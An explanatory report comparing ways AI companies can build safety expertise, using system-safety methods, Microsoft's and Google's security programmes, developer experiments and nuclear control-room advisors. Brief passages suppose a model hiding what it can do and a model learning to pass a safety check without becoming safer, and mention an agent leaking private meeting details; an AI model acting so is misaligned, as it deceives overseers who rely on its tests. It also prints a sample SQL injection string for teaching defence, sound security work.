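Roel Dobbe, Heidy Khlaaf and others who work in system safety, the field that STPA comes from, see this as part of a wider problem. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run and use it, and that AI developers concentrate too much on the model. Mylius cites Dobbe's 2022 argument for using STPA in AI safety and Khlaaf's 2023 proposal to apply it to behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact.

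If harm can come from parts that all work properly, testing each part separately will miss it. Safety engineers have spent decades developing methods for this problem, and more ML training would not teach those methods. A thorough test of the model's knowledge or honesty might not have revealed the email leak, for example, because the agent was truthfully explaining why the meeting had moved.

The evidence that developers lack these skills is indirect. Companies describe no systematic method in their frameworks and seldom ask for one in their job advertisements, but they may use such methods without publishing them. Some ideas from the older field have also entered AI research under other names. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a large group of papers on keeping learning agents within set limits, and they trace this work to control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and other automatic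 controls.

Sceptics can reply that safety engineers' methods depend on people already understanding a system's parts and failures. This is a serious problem for Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method that engineers used on the space shuttle. In FMEA, analysts list everything a part does and every way it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model does, and a failure that was rare last month may become common once users share a new way to cause it.

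This objection applies less to STPA, which needs no probabilities. An analyst can ask what happens if the agent sends the wrong email without knowing why the model would write it. But the analyst needs a list of the agent's possible actions and a clear idea of what counts as safe. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because they thought it too difficult to write precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents.

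Even when an agent has only three tools, it is easy to overlook something. A rule about email would not by itself stop the agent from writing the reason for the change into the meeting's description, where colleagues could read it. An agent that can write and run its own programs has far more ways to reveal the reason. If a model were deliberately hiding what it could do, an analyst using STPA could list this as a hazard, but ML researchers would have to work out how to detect it.

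Safety engineers can help most with products that have a limited set of actions, and with the human arrangements around any model, such as who can shut it down and what might delay them. They can help less with measuring what a new general-purpose model can do.

### How practitioners responded

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies, introduced them to the safety engineering methods STPA and FMEA, and asked for their first reactions. The interviewees thought the methods could bring useful structure to their work but would be difficult to fit into the fast pace of ML companies. Most interviews lasted about an hour, so the findings are opinions about the methods, not results from using them. All 30 already worked on the social and ethical risks of ML, and only two were engineers, so the study is weak evidence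 of how ordinary ML engineers would respond to hazard analysis.

Rismani and colleagues also describe a more pessimistic earlier study of eight people, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support ML. Martelaro's team attributed this to speed, weak incentives and a tendency to underestimate the effort of making ML systems robust.

Hiring safety engineers would not remove most of these obstacles. The engineers would still need the ML team to spend time explaining the system and to agree to design changes. In later work, including that of Mylius and of Doshi and colleagues, researchers mainly demonstrate the methods themselves. No known study has given ML engineers and safety engineers the same AI system and compared the hazards they found.

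### Barriers for experienced specialists

Some barriers have little to do with learning ML. Candidates for the institute's virologist role must pass security vetting that typically requires around ten years' residence in the UK, which excludes most of the world's virologists. The institute can consider only UK nationals for its senior software engineer role.

Specialists may also find that their colleagues put less value on their methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, which includes uplift studies. The 32 technical researchers in the survey worked across disciplines less often than those in governance or those studying AI's effects on people and society. They also tended to value research with human participants less than those studying AI's effects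 did.

Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had held back their own research of this kind, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3, finding participants at 1.8 and finding collaborators at 1.7. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had dropped a $300,000 study of people after losing a grant. These are barriers to research rather than to getting hired, and about 71% of the survey respondents were academics, but a behavioural scientist who joins an AI safety team could well face the same barriers.

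Interviews from 2026 covered hiring with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Nine of them did not know what employers were looking for, and three organisations had trouble judging experience from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the AI safety community. One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

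Seven of the 18 interviewees could no longer keep trying. Someone with more than 20 years in public health responded to the interviews by saying they had repeatedly heard that government staff were too rigid for AI safety work, although public health often involves decisions under great uncertainty.

Employers had reasons for caution. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that some people with impressive records did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so the sample probably contains more frustrated applicants than usual. Many also wanted jobs in operations, policy or management, but a virologist applying to run biology evaluations may find it much easier to show an employer how their experience is relevant.

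## Microsoft and Google: training software engineers in security and building safer tools

Software companies faced a similar choice long before AI companies did. Most of their engineers knew little about how attackers break into programs, and the companies had too few security specialists to check everything. Microsoft taught its engineers security and set up a small team of specialists to support them. Google put more of its effort into tools that prevent engineers from making certain mistakes.

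### The Windows security push

In 2002 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates emailed all employees, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Although Windows Server 2003 was by then complete enough for customers to test, the Windows team held a "security push". Team members took a security course, worked out how an attacker might get in (threat modelling), and then reviewed and tested the code for flaws.

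Lipner and Howard, who both worked in Microsoft's security unit, describe the push and what came after it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). They don't say how many people Microsoft trained, but the course was for every developer, tester, program manager and documentation writer in the product groups involved. The training typically took half a day. They thought it worked best when a whole team took it just before a push, because everyone then used what they had learned straight away.

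Microsoft could not rely on universities to train engineers in security. Lipner and Howard found that even graduates who had studied security usually knew more about cryptography than about the ordinary coding mistakes attackers exploit. Microsoft made its own training annual because some kinds of flaw had become much more important within four years.

About two years after the push, senior management approved a permanent version of the process, called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The SDL became compulsory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in organisations. A stand-alone game for young children was exempt.

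### An adviser for each product

The central security team existed before the push, and Microsoft deliberately kept it small relative to its engineering workforce. The team wrote the rules, taught the courses, investigated flaws that outsiders reported and gave each product team an adviser, called a "security buddy".

A product team asked for its adviser while it was still planning. The adviser reviewed the plans, said what security work a project of that size and risk would need, and told the team's managers whether it was on schedule. Advisers were supposed to help teams solve their own problems, because if they had solved the problems themselves, the central team would have had to grow as fast as the rest of the company.

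Two to six months before a product was finished, the central team carried out a final security review. Reviewers interviewed the product team and rechecked bugs it had dismissed as harmless. They also tested whether the product could withstand attacks that had recently worked on similar software. For a major release, they tried to break in themselves. If they found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to fix the flaws and also deal with the cause, for instance by improving the team's training.

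Microsoft relied on its central team as well as on trained engineers. Lipner and Howard considered this team critical, partly because it meant that somebody outside the product team did the final review. An AI company that copied this arrangement would have its ML engineers do most of the safety work, but would still need a group of specialists to teach them and judge the results.

### Fewer security bulletins

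Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes a flaw in a released product. Lipner and Howard chart the results. Microsoft's *Security Progress at Microsoft* quotes a progress report in which Gates gave exact counts for slightly different periods.

| Product | What Gates compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server | First 320 days of Windows 2000 and of Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
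| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures cover only bulletins rated critical or important. The SQL Server and Exchange teams each held a security push before releasing a service pack, which is a collection of fixes for a product already on sale.

The Exchange result could just about be due to chance. If each of its eight bulletins had been equally likely to come before or after the service pack, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The figure is about 2% for SQL Server and far lower for Windows.

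Even if the fall in bulletins is real, the number of flaws may not have fallen by the same amount. The count includes only flaws that people found and Microsoft then fixed, so it depends on how hard people looked. SQL Server and Exchange had been on sale for some time before their service packs, and outsiders may already have found the easiest flaws. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards, knowing which product they belonged to.

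Outsiders argued about the measure at the time. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* called on the company to publish more about how well the process was working. In an article on Windows Vista, Microsoft conceded that the merits of vulnerability counts were debatable, but called them "the only concrete metric we have". Lipner and Howard themselves wrote that it was too early for conclusive claims.

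### How much of this was training?

*Security Progress at Microsoft* credits training along with a dozen other kinds of work, including code review, automated code analysis and compiler improvements. Microsoft reported no results for a team that had only the training, so it's impossible to tell from the bulletin counts how much training contributed. The controlled studies of developers in the next case come closer to isolating its effect.

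Most of the code in SQL Server and Exchange existed before anyone took the course, so better habits in writing new code can't explain much of the fall in their figures. The teams must mainly have found and removed old flaws. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* says this was the purpose of a push, because most developers had little or no security expertise when they wrote the old code. The course probably helped them know what to look for, but they also needed time to look. The pushes disrupted product teams' schedules, and Lipner and Howard say the pushes would have been much harder without active support from top management.

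Other changes protected Windows regardless of how much its developers knew about security. Automated tools found many coding errors. The final review also had a large effect on how Microsoft configured the product before shipping it. Microsoft's policy included turning off features that most customers didn't need. A flaw in a feature that is turned off puts fewer customers at risk, so the number of serious bulletins could fall even if the code contained as many flaws as before. In its first two years, the web server in Windows Server 2003 had only one bulletin, for a component that Microsoft did not install by default.

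The central team thought threat modelling was the most valuable part of the process, and that trying to break into a finished product was a much less useful way to make it secure. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that AI safety cases depend too heavily on testing finished models. The central team was judging a process it ran itself, but its views suggest that a company adapting Microsoft's course for ML engineers should spend more of it on working out what could go wrong than on testing.

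### What went wrong in 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had obtained one of the signing keys that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that somebody has logged in, and used it to forge those confirmations.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand but stopped after a large outage in 2021, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open business and government accounts too. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, with the help of detailed logs it had paid extra for.

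The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that brought together government and industry to investigate major incidents, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board said the company had drifted away from the principles in Gates's email. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months. At the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

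More training might have helped someone catch the flaw that let a consumer key give access to business accounts. It would probably not have helped with the old key, because Microsoft already knew that the key should be retired. To finish the automatic system, Microsoft would have had to prioritize it over other work, and the Board's main complaint was that Microsoft had not put security first. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI. The Board recommended that Microsoft consider putting new features aside until it had made substantial security improvements, much as the Windows team had done in 2002.

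The case shows that a company can train its engineers, set up a respected process and still let security become a lower priority over the next 20 years. It doesn't show that the earlier training failed. The intrusion affected an online service, whereas the 2002 push was for software that customers ran themselves, and nobody knows how many more flaws Microsoft would have had without the training.

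### Training, deputy chiefs and pay since then

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. After the Board's report, it also promised to add deputy security chiefs to its product teams and to link part of senior leaders' pay to security, SecurityWeek reported.

By April 2025 every Microsoft employee had a security goal that counted in performance reviews, and 50,000 had taken part in the company's security academy, according to *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft's 14 deputy security chiefs had all listed and ranked the risks in their areas. The company then added three more deputies, covering suppliers, European cybersecurity law, and business functions such as marketing and finance, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). By July 2026 more than 99% of full-time employees had completed a mandatory course, according to *Securing our future*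 (2026).

The pay incentive looks small, at least for the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders says that 70% of his annual cash bonus depended on financial results and 30% on operational performance. The financial part paid out at 117% of its target and the operational part at about 152%. GeekWire's *Satya Nadella's pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reports that the bonus came to $9.56 million and that security counted towards executives' pay for the first time that year. These figures imply that the operational part was worth about $3.4 million. If security counted only there, it affected less than 4% of Nadella's total pay. The link may be stronger for other executives.

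Most of these figures measure effort. A completion rate of 99% shows that people took a course, but not that they made fewer mistakes afterwards. Microsoft also reported that engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points since February 2024, but didn't give the scale. Progress on the initiative's own objectives has been gradual. It had 28 objectives in November 2025, and by July 2026 Microsoft had fully met three and was close to meeting three more, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

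The 2026 results also include technical controls that don't rely on anyone remembering their training. For example, default settings now stop 83% of Microsoft's software-building systems from downloading outside code from unapproved sources. Microsoft still argues that lasting security takes culture and accountability as well as tools.

### Google's case against relying on training

Christoph Kern, who works in Google's security engineering organisation, argues in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that teaching developers to avoid common flaws has not worked, because even experts who fully understand a flaw sometimes make the mistake that causes it. A large program can have thousands of places where a developer needs to be careful.

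Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a slip would create a flaw, and developers get each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one flaw is 63%. If training halves the number of slips, that chance falls only to 39%, and one flaw may be all an attacker needs. In this invented example, the training is well worth having because it prevents half the flaws, but it doesn't make the program safe.

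Some mistakes also depend on facts that a developer has no practical way of knowing. In one of Kern's examples, a developer notices that a program never releases some of the memory it uses, and adds code to release it. But another part of the program, which somebody else wrote, still needs that memory, so the change creates a flaw that attackers may be able to exploit. The official guidance is not to use memory after releasing it, which is correct but doesn't help a developer who doesn't know about the other code.

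Kern therefore treats these flaws as faults in developers' tools. If a programming language makes it easy to create a dangerous flaw, somebody eventually will, so specialists should change the language or the software around it.

### A database that refuses ordinary text

One common flaw is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A shop's website might look up a customer's orders with this command:

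`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ana'`

The program makes the command by joining fixed text to whatever name the visitor typed. If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name, the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The database now looks for orders where the customer is x or where a equals a. Since a always equals a, it returns everyone's orders.

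Developers have known the remedy for years, which is to send the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never reads it as part of a command. But it is hard to do this every time, so Google changed the interface its developers use for Spanner, one of its databases. Instead of ordinary text, the interface accepts only commands of a special type called TrustedSqlString, which developers can build only from trusted pieces, such as text written in the program itself or in a trusted settings file.

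A developer who tries to join the visitor's text to the command gets an error, and the program won't compile. To make it work, the developer writes a command with a gap in it and sends the name separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = @name`

If someone types the malicious text now, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds nobody. The developer didn't need to know what SQL injection is, but a security specialist had to understand it thoroughly, decide which text counted as trusted, and design an interface that developers could still use without much trouble.

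### Results at Google

Google used the same method against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another person's web browser, where it can read or change that person's data. About ten years before Kern's article, Google typically found tens of these flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. By 2024 the number was in the low single digits for all the applications built on its safer frameworks combined. No one had ever reported one in Google Photos' web application. SQL injection had almost disappeared from Google's own code.

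A small team of security engineers maintains these tools for web applications and helps the many thousands of developers who use them. Introducing the tools took more work. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Bangert, 2021) describes a two-year programme at Google that combined safer interfaces, an automatic checker and expert advice for developers.

All of these results come from Google, and Kern is describing his own employer's work. He gives round numbers and no comparison group, and much else may have changed at Google in ten years. But the evidence is stronger than Microsoft's. The fall is much larger, and it is easy to see how the tools caused it, since code with the flaw usually doesn't compile. Both kinds of flaw also remained common elsewhere, and came second and third in a 2023 industry list of the most stubborn weaknesses.

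The tools do not cover everything. Some older code is exempt from the rules, and a mistake in the shared tools could affect every application that uses them. Kern also assumes that developers won't deliberately bypass the checks, because a colleague reviews their code. And a bank's application faces different threats from a photo editor, so somebody still has to consider what could go wrong with each product.

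With Google's method, thousands of developers can manage with very little security knowledge, at least about these flaws. The few specialists who design the tools need to understand software engineering very well or work closely with people who do. Google's security engineers usually build the frameworks with the engineers who maintain them.

### Safe defaults in model training

An AI company's ML engineers would need much less safety training if their tools made it impossible to build unsafe models. Such tools would be much harder to create than tools that prevent SQL injection.

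Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, starts from an invariant, a property that must hold whatever users or attackers do. For the database, the invariant is that every command consists only of trusted text. A program can check this because it depends on where the text came from, not on what it means. Whether a model is deceiving someone depends on what its answer means and what the model knows, and nobody has a reliable automatic test for that. For other problems, such as emergent misalignment before its discovery, developers don't know in advance what to check for.

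Google's check also works because every command has to go through the same interface. A model has no single part through which all its behaviour passes, and any training example might affect how it responds to an unrelated request. A tool could reject training data labelled as harmful, but the remaining data might still produce an unsafe model.

The property also has to hold after later changes. The compiler repeats its check whenever developers change the program, and the result covers everything the program could do. A company can rerun its safety tests after each stage of a model's training, but passing them covers only the situations tested. The unlearning trial included a retraining attack for this reason.

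Kern's assumption that nobody is trying to get around the checks may not hold either. If a company rewarded a model for passing a safety check, the model might learn to pass it without becoming safer.

Safe defaults look more practical for the steps people take when training and releasing a model. Google's systems run software in a sensitive role only with proof that a trusted system built it from reviewed code. An AI company could similarly block the release of any model without a record of the required evaluations, or any training run that uses data from an unknown source. Engineers then couldn't forget these steps, though the checks wouldn't show whether the evaluations were any good.

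Companies can also limit what a model does after training. Google puts a program between its engineers and its live systems to check risky actions before they happen. Doshi and colleagues proposed a very similar check for their calendar agent.

Misuse filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers and the activation probes in Gemini, share one advantage of safe defaults. A few people build them, and they then cover requests to many products without any work by those products' engineers. But they estimate whether a request is harmful, so they make mistakes. Kern similarly says that Gmail's spam filters are very good but can't be completely accurate, especially against a targeted attack.

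Google's tools prevent flaws that security specialists had understood for years. AI companies can similarly build specialists' knowledge into tools once they understand a failure well enough to specify it, and then they may need only a few specialists for many engineers. Until then, somebody has to notice when a model does something new and worrying. The ML engineers who train the model will often see the evidence first, so they need to know enough about safety to recognise it.

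## Experiments on security knowledge and expert help

Microsoft's figures can't isolate the effect of training. Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of what developers know from the effect of the help and instructions they get. Some surveyed many teams, and others gave people the same programming job with different instructions.

### Android developers with and without experts

For their 2020 paper *From Needs to Actions to Secure Apps?*, Weir, Hermann and Fahl emailed 55,000 Android developers in 2019 and got 330 usable replies (335 according to the abstract) to a survey about security. They then ran automatic scanners on the developers' apps.

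Only 17% of the developers had help from professional security experts. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all developers of this kind is at most about 22%. Security champions, who are non-experts with a particular interest in security, were about as common, at 18%. About 7% of developers had both.

The survey asked developers about five security practices: working out who might attack the app, keeping outside components up to date, scanning the code automatically, reviewing the code for security problems, and hiring specialists to attack the app. Use of these practices correlated more strongly with expert help (0.56) than with developers' self-rated security knowledge (0.27).

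Some of the link between expert help and checks is almost automatic, because the experts' most common job was attacking the app, which is also one of the five checks. More than half of the developers worked alone, so they had no teammates to act as a champion or review their code. Companies whose apps need security are also more likely to both hire experts and run checks.

Neither the checks nor developers' knowledge predicted fewer problems in the apps, which were scanned for cryptography errors, leaks of private data and insecure connections. More expert help was associated with slightly worse results for cryptography (a correlation of −0.17).

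Weir and colleagues suggest that experts persuade teams to use more cryptography, which gives them more chances to get it wrong. The scanner could find faulty cryptography but could not detect when an app lacked cryptography it needed. For example, an app that saves medical records unencrypted has no cryptography errors. If an expert gets the team to encrypt the records in ten places and the team makes mistakes in two, the app is probably safer but its score is worse.

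This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The result could also be chance, because they calculated 12 correlations between the developers' answers and the scanners' findings. If nothing were related and the 12 were independent, at least one would look this strong about 18% of the time. The scanners also raised false alarms and could not separate a team's own code from the ready-made libraries that make up most of an app. The study is therefore weak evidence against experts. An AI company could easily misread its own figures in the same way if a team with a safety specialist reports more failures because someone is looking for them.

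### Knowing how to protect passwords and being asked to

The best experiments on developers' knowledge concern passwords. A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, and compare hashes when somebody logs in. A hash is the result of a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The website should also add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. The calculation should be slow, so that guessing passwords takes a long time.

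In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration page for a social network. They told ten students to store passwords securely, and seven at least hashed them. They told the other ten that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use, and all ten left the passwords unprotected.

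In interviews afterwards, nine of those ten understood the basics of hashing and six could explain salting. One had rated their own knowledge of password storage at 7 out of 7.

Knowledge did not guarantee a good result among the students given the security instruction either. One could explain both hashing and salting but used an outdated method that scored 1 out of 7. Another could explain neither but scored 6, because Spring, one of the study's two programming toolkits, had a ready-made function for storing passwords. A third said "I'm lazy" when the interviewer asked why they had ignored the instruction.

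The five students had access to Spring's function but received no security instruction, and none of them used it. Google avoided this problem by making its safer database interface compulsory.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the experiment to 40 students and asked the 20 without the instruction why they had stored passwords insecurely. Eight had not realised that hashing and salting mattered for this job, and two thought their passwords were already secure. Another eight thought security was outside the task, put working features first, or knew security was necessary but gave no reason for leaving it out. The remaining two had tried to add it and given up. By their own account, about half lacked the knowledge, and most of the rest had it but did not use it.

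### The same job for freelancers

Students may not bother to protect the passwords of imaginary users. Of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. So Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers for a similar job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*). The table leaves out one freelancer who suspected the job was a study. "Good practice" means a score of at least 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale.

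| | With a security instruction | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Students who tried to protect passwords | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Students who hashed them | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who hashed them in their first version | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers whose first version followed good practice | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Freelancers who got the instruction were much more likely to try, but most of them still fell short of good practice. Eight freelancers in the study used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters, so anyone can reverse it. One of them thought it was "very tough to decrypt".

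When a freelancer submitted work that stored passwords unprotected, the supposed start-up asked for secure storage. Of the 18 who were asked, 12 then hashed the passwords, but only four followed good practice. The request seems to have been largely what got freelancers to try, but they needed knowledge or a good tool to succeed.

Freelancers also seem to have seen security as extra work. At €100, 11 of 31 accepted the job when the description asked for secure storage, and 12 of 18 when it didn't. Afterwards, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even when not told to, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version. This is a reason to be careful with self-ratings like those from ARENA.

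In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) reports that 36 developers with company jobs produced more secure code than the students and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers. But the instruction still had a significant effect on the company developers. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report that the instruction also mattered in code review, when 44 freelancers commented on code that stored passwords insecurely.

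A vaguer prompt may help much less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers asked some developers to write down how their code should behave before writing it. This made password storage only slightly more secure, and many developers who were confident in their approach still got it wrong.

### What goes wrong when everyone is trying

In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) examined 94 entries to a programming contest whose participants all knew that security counted. Each team had just under two weeks to write a secure log, a link between a cash machine and a bank, or a shared database. Teams earned points for speed and features and lost points when rivals broke their program's security. The researchers spent about six months analyzing the code and the rivals' 866 attacks, and identified 182 separate flaws.

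In 78% of projects, the team had left out a necessary protection or misunderstood how to apply one. Only 21% contained a slip, where the team had the right idea but made a programming error. (Some projects had both.)

The cash machine task shows the difference. An attacker on the line between the machine and the bank could record a genuine message and send it again later. Seven of the 27 teams had no defence against this, presumably because they hadn't thought of it. Another team numbered each message and checked the number against a list of those already used, but the program never added numbers to the list, so the check never caught anything.

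Few teams missed the obvious protections. Of the 79 projects that needed encryption, only five had none. But 23 had no proper way to detect tampering with the encrypted data, which is a separate problem from keeping it secret.

About three quarters of the teams had taken a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography, and the lectures had covered every protection the contest required. Even so, these teams produced 33 of the 42 projects that missed a less obvious requirement, which is roughly their share of the contest. Votipka and colleagues found no significant effect of either the courses or programming experience on any type of flaw. The researchers did not assign teams to the courses at random, and the other teams may have learned security elsewhere, so the courses could have helped more than this comparison suggests, though they clearly left large gaps.

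Slips were easier to deal with. Rival teams exploited all but one of them, so a reviewer would probably have found them too. Teams that wrote each security check once, instead of repeating it throughout the program, made about a third as many slips, other things being equal. Automatic tools might have caught many of the slips but would have missed most of the other flaws, which often came from the program's design. In another round of the contest, teams with a detailed initial design introduced fewer flaws. This fits the high value Microsoft's security team put on threat modelling.

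### Who finds other people's mistakes

Reviewing someone else's code is closer to what a safety evaluator does. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to look for flaws in a small web application. None found all three previously confirmed flaws, and the more experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate.

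Years of experience may be a poor measure of security knowledge. In an earlier study, Votipka's team compared hackers with professional software testers and found that their experience seemed to differ mainly in the variety of flaws they had come across, including flaws they had only read or heard about. Someone who has tested the same product for ten years may have seen fewer kinds of flaw than someone who has spent two years attacking many products.

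Building software also seems to help people break it. Mazurek, Levin and colleagues (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, found that teams that had also built a program for the contest were significantly better at finding security flaws in other teams' work. But those teams had just spent two weeks on the same problem, so they may have done better because they knew the task rather than because they were better engineers.

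### What this predicts for the two routes

If ML engineers behave like these developers, teaching them safety will do little to improve their work on tasks that don't mention it. A company would also have to set specific requirements, such as testing every filter on long prompts before release. Writing these requirements takes little effort, but somebody has to know which ones are needed. The contest teams mostly failed on protections that nobody had specified. A few safety specialists could therefore improve the work of many engineers by writing requirements and reviewing designs early, much as Microsoft's security advisers did.

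The comparison of hackers and testers also suggests that engineers might gain more from studying many real failures of different kinds than from more lectures on general principles. Past incidents and practice attacks would be good course material, and a company already has some of both.

The evidence is thinner for safety specialists who learn ML, because none of these studies followed security experts learning to program. Safety specialists would presumably need fewer reminders to think about safety and would already know more kinds of failure in their own field. If the result from Mazurek's team reflects more than familiarity with the task, it suggests that specialists should train some models themselves, as ARENA's participants do, as well as learn to interpret test results.

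### Where AI is different

Password storage has a known solution. According to the freelancer paper by Naiakshina and colleagues, every student who stored passwords securely copied code from somewhere else to do it. An engineer told to make a model honest has no equivalent code to copy, so instructions will probably achieve less on such problems. They should work better for routine steps, such as recording where training data came from.

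The researchers could also score the passwords on a fixed scale and count successful attacks on the contest programs, but a model can pass its safety tests and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. The flaws in these studies were in code that one person wrote and another could read, whereas a model's harmful behavior may come from thousands of training examples, none of which looks wrong by itself.

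Being asked to think about safety probably matters less for full-time safety staff, whose job already requires it, than for engineers who train general models and whose targets are mostly about performance. MATS found that companies fill many safety implementation jobs from this second group. Engineers who move into those jobs will be asked to think about safety as part of their new role, but their former colleagues won't be unless the company changes their instructions too.

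These experiments also predate today's coding agents. Like the freelancers' client, an engineer who hands work to an agent has to know enough to ask for a protection and to notice when the result only appears to include it.

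## Nuclear control rooms: an engineer beside the operators or an operator with a degree

After a serious accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted more engineering knowledge in the control rooms of nuclear power plants. It could put an engineer beside the operators or require some of the operators to have an engineering education. AI companies face nearly the same choice, and the NRC has more than 40 years' experience with it.

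### How the operators misread the reactor

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the water that carried heat away from the reactor core was kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The pressure came from a tank called the pressuriser, which held water with a cushion of steam above it. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opened.

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps elsewhere in the plant stopped, the pressure rose and the valve opened. The reactor shut down as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and the reactor began to lose water. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

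The operators now had two readings that seemed to conflict. The pressure was falling, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had learned to treat that level as a guide to the amount of water in the whole system, and to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because without the steam cushion a sudden change in pressure could damage the pipes. So when emergency pumps started adding water automatically, the operators cut the flow back within about five minutes, and about half the core eventually melted. The level had actually been rising because water was moving towards the open valve while steam formed elsewhere.

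Basic physics would have helped, because the boiling point of water depends on its pressure, and anyone who compared the temperature and pressure readings could have worked out that the water was boiling. But the unit's head of technical support arrived within an hour and was puzzled by the same readings. The leak stopped after more than two hours, when a shift supervisor who had just come in suggested closing a backup valve. Seeing the problem fresh may have mattered as much as knowing the theory.

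Other people already had the knowledge the operators lacked. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut off the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then pressed for clearer instructions to operators, but Three Mile Island had not received any by the time of the accident.

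Investigators concluded that crews needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal events. The NRC's task force wanted people with engineering competence at each plant to assess accidents as they happened and to study what had gone wrong before.

### A temporary job that became permanent

The NRC responded by requiring every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980, two months after it wrote to plants about the requirement. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021) describes the job. An advisor needed a degree or the equivalent in science or engineering, and training in accident analysis and in how that plant behaves when something goes wrong. In an emergency the advisor reported to the shift supervisor and recommended what to do, but did not command the crew or touch the controls. This left one person free to work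 out what was happening while the others responded.

The NRC meant the advisors to be temporary. NUREG-0737, its 1980 list of requirements following the accident, said plants might no longer need them once supervisors and senior operators were better qualified and control rooms were better designed. Operators then faced tougher examinations and trained more on simulators, and the NRC required a display summarising the plant's safety status. By 1993, senior operators' courses included much of what advisors learned. But the NRC never said how much improvement would be enough, and in 2021 every operating US power reactor still had an advisor on shift.

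### The argument over combining the roles

In *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981), the NRC was already warning plants about faults in how they ran their advisor programmes. One proposed solution was to give the advisor's job to a senior operator with a degree.

Letters between the NRC (1984) and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards show that experts disagreed about this. Jesse Ebersole, who chaired the committee, thought some "new, green" advisors might do more harm than good in a control room, even though they met the formal requirements. Ebersole still wanted a separate advisor, because someone who isn't running the plant sees it differently. For example, Ebersole argued that a third person in the cockpit would have kept an Air Florida jet from hitting a bridge in Washington.

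The NRC's staff telephoned the crash's lead investigator, who disagreed. The staff also pointed out that a presidential task force had found no safety reason to add a third crew member to new jets. The comparison is of limited use because a flight engineer helps run the aircraft, whereas an advisor had no controls to operate.

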